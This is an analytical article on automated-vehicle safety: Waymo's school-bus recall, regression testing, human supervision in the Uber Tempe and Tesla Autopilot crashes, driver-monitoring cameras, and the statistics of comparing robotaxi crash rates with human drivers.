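In its recall query, dated November 6, 2026 and announced three days later, NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date, November 17, 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out a rate. If, for example, there were ten incidents in the two months before the remedy and 12 in the four months after it, most would have happened afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from five to three. The fix may therefore have helped, but it did not end the passes.

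Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If March 25 was the last violation, its cars have since gone about 20 school weeks without a citation. When an event has not occurred for *n* weeks, a rough 95% upper limit on its weekly rate is 3 ÷ *n*. Here that limit is 0.15, a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025. This is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where all 519 buses have cameras, provided that Waymo's cars still meet as many buses as before. In cities without such cameras, a lack of citations is much weaker evidence. The improvement also came months after the remedy date, so it does not show that the recall's remedy was adequate.

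### Comparison with human drivers

Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, only 24 of them to Waymo. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

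Koopman compares violations by Waymo cars and human drivers relative to the size of each group. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations amount to 12 per 100 cars. The area has roughly 700,000 residents, and he puts the human figure at about 1%. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo because a robotaxi works most of the day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that a fleet of 2,000 vehicles drives two million miles a week. That is 1,000 miles per vehicle, at least four times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for distance cuts the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. It may be smaller still, since robotaxis do more of their driving on city streets where school buses stop.

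These figures also combine the periods before and after the fix, while Peña's claim concerned only the period after it. A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses, for both human drivers and Waymo vehicles. NHTSA has asked how many such encounters each Waymo vehicle has had, but the public figures are not enough to make this comparison.

Human drivers also seem to learn from citations. About 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. A citation doesn't change how a Waymo car drives until engineers find the fault and release new software, although a good fix then reaches every car.

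### Catching a regression before it spreads

A fixed suite of scenarios that every release must pass is the most obvious protection. Waymo's regression appeared after the car had slowed or stopped correctly, so a test that ended once the car stopped would have missed it. The simulated bus should keep its arm out for a minute or more while traffic builds up, and the car should pass the test only if it stays still until the signals turn off. Some versions of the test should hide the signals from the car. In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's evaluation, a car came from the side of a bus and drove around its front, close to students getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car.

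Each scenario also needs many runs. If small variations in traffic trigger a fault in 2% of runs, testers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test suite covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and the simulator may differ from the road.

Replaying recorded encounters makes testing less dependent on the scenarios engineers can imagine. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, so its recordings must include many stopped school buses. Engineers can run a new release on these recordings and flag every case where the old version waited and the new one would have moved. They still have to judge which version was right, though here a simple rule against moving while a stop arm is out would be enough. The main weakness is that a recording becomes unrealistic as soon as the new software acts differently, because the other road users in it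 are reacting to a car that waited. The first movement would have been enough to fail the release for this regression, but replay could miss a mistake that develops over several seconds.

Developers can also run the new version silently in cars that the old version is driving. The new version receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, but its commands do not reach the brakes or steering. This exposes it to current conditions, which could have mattered in 2025 because Waymo probably did much of its testing of the August release during the school holidays, when few school buses run. However, the car needs enough computing power to run both versions, and the new version encounters only the situations that the old one gets the car into.

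In a staged release, a company installs new software in a few cars first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The August release took about four weeks to spread through Waymo's fleet, and the first known event came after that. A small group of cars can easily miss a rare fault. If the fault affects one bus encounter in 200, and the first group meets 20 stopped buses a week, the chance of seeing it within four weeks is:

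1 − 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 33%

Staging therefore works best with a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance that halts or reverses the release. Waymo could have decided to restore the previous version as soon as any car drove away from a school bus whose signals were on. Applying that rule on September 22 might have prevented many of the 12 citations, the first of which was for an event three days later. However, restoring the previous version loses whatever the new one improved, and the rule works only if someone recognises that an event meets the condition.

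Staging also delays repairs. The hotfix took 12 days to reach every car, and Austin recorded further passes in that time. Meanwhile, a company can protect people by restricting where or when its cars drive. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo declined. Koopman suggests narrower limits, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops near their pickup times, which school districts publish.

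Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and began to lift the restriction in June with new software. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of its cars again drove into a construction zone on November 5. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market. Waymo itself decided in June that its cars were ready to return, but in California it must now convince the Department of Motor Vehicles that it has corrected the faults.

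## The human supervisor as a safety layer

A fault that testing before release misses may do no harm if a person in the car corrects it. Companies rely on this argument when they put imperfect systems on public roads. Uber relied on a paid operator to supervise its car in Tempe, and Tesla relies on its customers to supervise theirs.

For the argument to work, the person must be paying attention when the system errs, notice the error in time, and still be able to correct it:

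share of errors corrected = chance of paying attention × chance of noticing in time × chance of correcting

Each chance after the first assumes that the previous step succeeded. If all three chances are 90%, the person corrects about 73% of errors. That is useful protection if the car makes a dangerous mistake once in ten years, but far too little if it makes one every day.

### Why attention fades

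Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly a sixth of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers worked on simulated flying tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when monitoring the gauges was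 their only task, so a second task, such as using a phone, adds to the danger.

The NTSB draws the awkward conclusion that a better system makes its operator more likely to become complacent. The effect on safety can be large:

miles between crashes = miles between dangerous errors ÷ share of errors the person misses

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of these errors, so it crashes every 100,000 miles. An update then cuts errors to one every 10,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and misses 5%, the car crashes every 200,000 miles, so the tenfold drop in errors only halves the crash rate. If the driver misses 20%, the car crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the update.

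### The operator in Tempe

Uber's operator had completed a three-week training course and had driven the route 73 times with the software engaged. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

Cabin video shows that the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. On her first pass along the section where the crash later happened, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, so she could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

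The operator broke an explicit rule against using phones, but the problem went beyond her. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the same rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors still rarely reviewed the cabin video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

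Uber had also removed the second operator about five months before the crash. A new tablet made it easier to log events, so the company decided that one person could both log them and watch the road, which allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her using the phone.

Uber could easily have tested this layer of protection by reviewing a randomly chosen hour of video from each operator and measuring how often they looked away. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, the company put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

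### The same crash in Williston and Delray Beach

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Ordinary car owners supervise it. In the three fatal crashes below, the cars checked the drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel.

| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
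|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Truck crossing the highway | Barrier where a ramp divides from the freeway | Truck crossing the highway |
| Impact speed | 74 mph | 71 mph | 69 mph |
| Software | Did not brake | Steered towards the barrier and accelerated | Did not brake |
| Driver | Hands detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use | No hands detected for the last 6 seconds; probably playing a phone game | No hands detected for almost the last 8 seconds |

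The NTSB found that all three drivers were inattentive and relied too heavily on the automation. It also criticised Tesla in each case for a design that let drivers disengage from driving. In both Florida crashes, it listed the truck driver's failure to yield as part of the probable cause.

The 2019 crash in Delray Beach repeated the 2016 crash in Williston almost exactly, even though Tesla had replaced the supplier Mobileye's vision system with its own. After the first crash, an obvious regression test for any replacement was to drive toward a dummy trailer placed across a test track. Tesla probably knew what the result would be, because it told the NTSB that the later car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed to respond to crossing traffic.

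A known limitation like this is a design choice, not in itself a testing failure. But Tesla was relying on drivers to compensate for it, and the Williston crash had shown that a driver might not. So the company had good reason to test whether ordinary drivers would notice a crossing truck after half an hour of uneventful Autopilot use. It is not publicly known whether it did. In 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to improve how their cars sense a driver's engagement. In February 2020, the agency's chairman said Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

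### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024, examining a group of 211 crashes that killed 14 people and injured 49. In 109 of the crashes, it had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. Most of the 109 drivers therefore would have had time to act if they had been watching. In the other 50 crashes, an attentive driver would have had less than five seconds and might not have been able to avoid some of them.

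On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update added checks when the driver switches on automatic steering and when the car approaches traffic controls. It also suspends the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to Teslarati.

NHTSA opened a recall query four months later. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency had also tested the warnings and, with the cabin camera covered, found no difference in when they began between the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla could have run this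 test before the release, since it requires only a car and tape to cover the camera.

Twenty crashes cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate, because calculating the rate requires knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure how attentive drivers were. In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the query opened, there was no public sign of a result.

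### When the warning comes too late

Even an attentive driver needs time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took about 2.7 seconds to start steering or braking, but the averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers who were holding a phone or looking at something else took longer. Once the driver responds, the car needs more time to slow down.

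A crash in China shows how little time a driver can have to respond to a warning. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway near Tongling, Anhui, with driver assistance engaged. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, steered, and pressed the brake pedal less than halfway. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and the three students inside died.

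The last speed in Xiaomi's timeline was about 97 km/h. If the car averaged 106 km/h (29.4 m/s) after the warning, it was between 59 and 118 metres from the barrier when the warning came. A driver who braked at 8 m/s² after one second would have needed:

stopping distance = 32.2 × 1 + 32.2² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 97 metres

Full braking could have prevented the impact only if the interval was near the top of Xiaomi's range. The driver reacted faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' review, so the late warning explains the outcome better than a slow response does. But the car had issued a distraction alert 16 minutes earlier and a hands-off warning eight minutes earlier, and an attentive driver might have spotted the roadworks before the software did.

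Sometimes the driver gets no warning. In October 2025, NHTSA opened inquiry PE25012 into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that FSD had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some cars appear to have stopped correctly at a red light and then driven into the junction. Others changed into an opposing lane with little notice. The agency wants to know whether such sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision".

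A driver has less reason to expect trouble from a car that has stopped at a light than from one approaching it too fast. If the stopped car pulls away at 2 m/s², it moves four metres in the first two seconds, which may be enough to put its front in the path of crossing traffic. A driver who has relaxed may take longer to stop it than one whose foot is already over the brake.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since addressed the fault there. A repeatable fault is easier to test, because engineers can send the car through the junction many times and measure how long a driver has to respond.

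NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to give the time between the first alert and the violation for each incident, and to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 80 reports and had added railway crossings to the inquiry. The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), although NHTSA's eight-month target had passed in June.

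### Avride's operators

Jones reports only one attempt to intervene in Avride's 16 crashes, which gives little support to the idea that trained professionals would succeed where ordinary customers might fail. But a successful intervention usually prevents a crash, which keeps it off the list. If Avride's operators had corrected 1,000 errors and missed 16, the list would look the same. Judging the operators requires knowing how many dangerous errors the software made in total, and Avride has not published that number.

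In August 2026, Avride recalled all 223 of its vehicles because the software could make them veer or change lanes without leaving a safe distance from a vehicle alongside. Avride stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that this left operators with "inadequate time to intervene effectively", in effect conceding that its main protection, the operators, did not work for this fault.

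Lack of time explains some crashes less well than others. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) also describes cars that failed to slow for stopped vehicles or struck stationary objects partly blocking the lane. An operator can see a stationary object well in advance, but it may be hard to tell whether the car will squeeze past until it is too late.

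In its defence, Avride says that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events, according to The Autopian. The only reported injury was minor, which fits this account. Avride also says that incidents per mile have steadily declined, according to The Machine Record.

The company finished installing the main fixes on April 27, before NHTSA opened its inquiry. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways manoeuvre. This should help when the software detects the danger but responds badly. In the recall, however, Avride gives the cause as the software's ability to make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". The warning will probably help less in those cases, because the software may not detect the danger.

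### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers tell drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, and argue that drivers who don't are responsible for the result. Some crashes support this argument. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Better perception in Autopilot would not have helped while the driver was overriding it.

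A Florida case is harder to judge. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

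Tesla said after the verdict that McGee was solely at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs maintain that he had been misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). These explanations are compatible, since a driver can behave recklessly partly because he believes the car will cope. The jury's division of responsibility reflects both.

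The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company and argue that the court should at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $129 million. A manufacturers' association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). As of November 9, 2026, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

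Similar crashes are still being reported. According to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's own data confirms that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further reports to NHTSA. An engaged system does not prove that the system caused the crash, but repeated crashes weaken the claim that misuse is simply a matter of individual drivers. NHTSA calls the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable, which means that a manufacturer can test for it.

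The best argument for supervised systems is that people also get distracted when they drive unaided. If a driver in an ordinary car reaches for a phone, nothing keeps the car in its lane. A supervised system could therefore prevent more crashes than it causes, even if its drivers pay less attention. Tesla's mileage figures offer some support for this, but Senator Edward Markey, citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA in June 2026 that the company's statistics appeared misleading and incomplete (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

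### Cameras that watch the driver

Many manufacturers now use a cabin camera to check where the driver is looking. This is clearly better than sensing force on the steering wheel, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The camera's value depends heavily on the rule that triggers the alarm.

Such rules can be tested against the Tempe video. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, but only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more, so an alarm set at three seconds would not have sounded for the other 16. On the final glance it would have sounded about three seconds before impact, which by the NTSB's calculation left her about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake fully. A rule based on the total time spent looking away would have worked much better. She had been looking down for a third of the drive, so the car could have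 alerted a supervisor and ended the trip long before it reached the pedestrian.

Drivers can also defeat a camera or ignore it. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses one to track the driver's gaze. The NTSB found that a BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead, and that phone use and overreliance on the automation had probably contributed. The driver was also impaired and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the crash is not a fair test of the camera alone. But it shows that a camera needs to be part of a system that does not keep driving when the person is plainly unfit to supervise.

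A more basic problem is that a driver can look at a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, and many had apparently expected the car to avoid it. Cameras can help with attention, but they cannot show whether a driver has understood that the system is about to fail, or give the driver more time to react.

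### Testing the driver and the car together

Victor and colleagues' experiment is close to the test a supervised system needs. In that test, engineers would recruit ordinary drivers, give them the instructions customers receive, and let them drive without incident for long enough to relax. The car would then make a realistic error, such as ignoring a crossing truck, and the engineers would record how many drivers prevented the collision. Using a soft dummy trailer on a closed track would make the test safe.

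The test should vary how much time the driver has. If 95% of drivers succeed with six seconds' notice but only 50% with three, the software must either give six seconds' notice or handle that error by itself. Engineers should also include errors without a warning, because NHTSA is examining those in PE25012. Recording gaze as well as braking would show whether the drivers who failed were looking away, did not recognise the error, or ran out of time, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

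Such tests are expensive because each driver can be surprised only once. After the first failure, people watch more carefully. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of drivers fail in a given situation, a company needs 59 drivers in a row who succeed:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Ten situations would therefore require about 590 people, which is a serious cost for a small developer but a modest one for a company that sells the system to millions.

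Even a well-run trial will probably make drivers seem more attentive than they are in ordinary use. Participants know that someone is watching them, and half an hour does not build the trust that comes from a year of trouble-free commuting. The company should recruit experienced owners and, with their consent, keep measuring their attention after release. If drivers look away more often as the software improves, the results of the original trial no longer apply.

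Companies that run test fleets could use a simpler check of their operators' attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A test car could show a harmless signal on the windscreen at unpredictable times and record how quickly the operator responds. This would quickly identify an operator who is watching television instead of the road, but it would not measure whether the operator can recognise a driving error.

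NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies, including planned ones, of how drivers respond when FSD breaks traffic rules. If Tesla tested drivers and software together before release, the test records should show which software errors Tesla expected drivers to catch and how often they caught them.

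## What miles driven can prove

The arithmetic behind the trial of 59 drivers also applies to miles driven, and it limits what a fleet's record can establish about rare harms.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails in each trial with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

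(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

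The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. To show that autonomous cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 11 billion miles. More frequent events require much less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles as enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

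The NTSB reports that the Tempe crash happened on an established test route, during the car's second loop that night. Uber's cars had reportedly driven the route about 50,000 times before the death. By the rule of three, this record could only show that the risk of a death was below about 1 in 17,000 passes. At 100 passes a day, that would still allow a death about every 170 days on average.

Even this bound on the failure rate is too low for the software alone, because operators were there to correct its errors. Most passes also did not test the situation that killed the pedestrian. If someone crossed outside a crosswalk on one pass in 1,000, the 50,000 passes included only 50 relevant trials. Even with no failures in those 50 trials, the failure rate could be as high as 6%.

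### Independent trials, unchanged software, unchanged roads

The rule assumes that one trial does not affect another, and that the software and roads stay the same. None of this is quite true of a robotaxi fleet. All the cars run similar software, so one storm or power cut can make many of them fail together. A million miles in dry weather therefore provides much less evidence than a million miles in varied conditions.

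Software updates make a low death rate harder to prove because each release has limited time to accumulate miles. If a release stays in service for six weeks and the fleet drives two million miles a week, it accumulates 12 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

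Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also combine data from different manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo has prevented so far. But it can't show that the next release is safe, as the school-bus regression of August 2025 demonstrated. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release to determine that.

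Where the cars drive also limits what their mileage can prove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, where its cars entered construction zones, and covers cities with little snow.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from its published figures, some of which are rounded. The intervals are calculated from those counts on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

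| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
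| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |

All these figures include crashes that another driver caused. This probably explains the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes, since a car can do little to stop someone driving into the back of it.

Waymo uses methods from its own peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%).

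This result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They included 64 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and including all 372 would have made Waymo look worse than human drivers. Waymo would be level with human drivers if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 crashes, which is unlikely because many of those were very minor.

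Some of the more detailed results are weaker than they sound. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval includes no difference. The study also found 19% more crashes with cyclists, but that figure is based on only three collisions, and the interval runs from a 62% reduction to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's newer data, with over five times the mileage, show a clear reduction in injuries to cyclists.

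Insurance claims are evidence that does not depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. Against recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Better cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo's involvement does make the study less independent than the IIHS study.

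Researchers can also compare types of crash without knowing the mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from every ADS operator. The share of ADS crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers hit and were hit equally often. This suggests that the software is good at avoiding some errors, but not that it crashes less often overall.

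Waymo's results do not apply to its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than those drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

### How far to trust the human benchmark

Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. In September 2026, Waymo said the data was "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That claim is too strong, because the figure would be about 513 without the correction. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for serious-injury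 and airbag-deployment crashes, so it may understate its reductions in those crashes.

The choice of roads has an even larger effect. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The IIHS benchmark covers a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's also includes the correction, but would still be about 4.6 without it.

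Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that most people would not report to the police. When Teoh and colleagues left those out, they found a 76% reduction, based on only five crashes. Waymo does better in each comparison, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco is quite uncertain.

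Injury rates are also hard to compare because robotaxis often drive empty. In the IIHS study, 48% of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This makes empty cars an unlikely explanation for most of the reduction.

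Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Even if excluding such drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes, from 58 to 29, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. Chance could explain the difference only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

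The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable types of road. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo could show a statistically significantly lower rate only if it had been involved in at most one fatal crash. It does not list fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. If all three of its crashes in the most serious category were fatal, the difference from six could easily be chance.

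### Tesla's figures

The miles between collisions that Tesla publishes for FSD reflect its drivers' choices as well as their supervision, because people decide when to switch FSD on and can take over when the road becomes difficult. The types of road can also create a large difference by themselves. Suppose that major collisions happen once every 6 million miles on freeways and once every 1.5 million on city streets, with or without FSD. If 90% of FSD miles but only 30% of manual miles are on freeways, then:

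FSD: 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 6 + 0.1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 4.6 million miles per collision

manual: 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ 6 + 0.7 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.9 million miles per collision

In this example, which uses invented numbers, FSD appears more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either type of road. The gap is close to the one Tesla reports. A fair comparison would match roads, weather and the age of the cars, and use the same definition of a collision.

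Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without mileage from the other companies, outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Which driver would have avoided the child?

A reference driver is the real or imagined person testers compare the software with. Whether the car did well or badly in a single crash can depend on which reference driver they choose, as it does in the Santa Monica collision of January 23, 2026.

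According to the NTSB's preliminary account, as reported by Land Line, five cars were queued at a junction with stop signs when a girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

Waymo's defence rests on its estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit at 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for its car. Waymo's research uses a model driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). If the estimate is right, the car's faster reaction was a real benefit, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

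But this comparison starts with both drivers travelling at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly beside a school at drop-off time. Suppose the modelled human takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². To hit the girl at 14 mph (6.26 m/s) after starting at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), this driver must have been the following distance away when she appeared:

7.6 × 1 + (7.6² − 6.26²) ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 8.8 metres

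A driver with the same reactions who was travelling at 10 mph (4.47 m/s) would need:

4.47 × 1 + 4.47² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 5.7 metres

The slower driver stops about three metres short of her, and still stops in time with a reaction time of half a second. The calculation assumes she appears at the same distance in both cases and ignores the time the brakes take to build up pressure. Even so, a modest difference in speed matters more here than the difference between Waymo's reactions and a human's.

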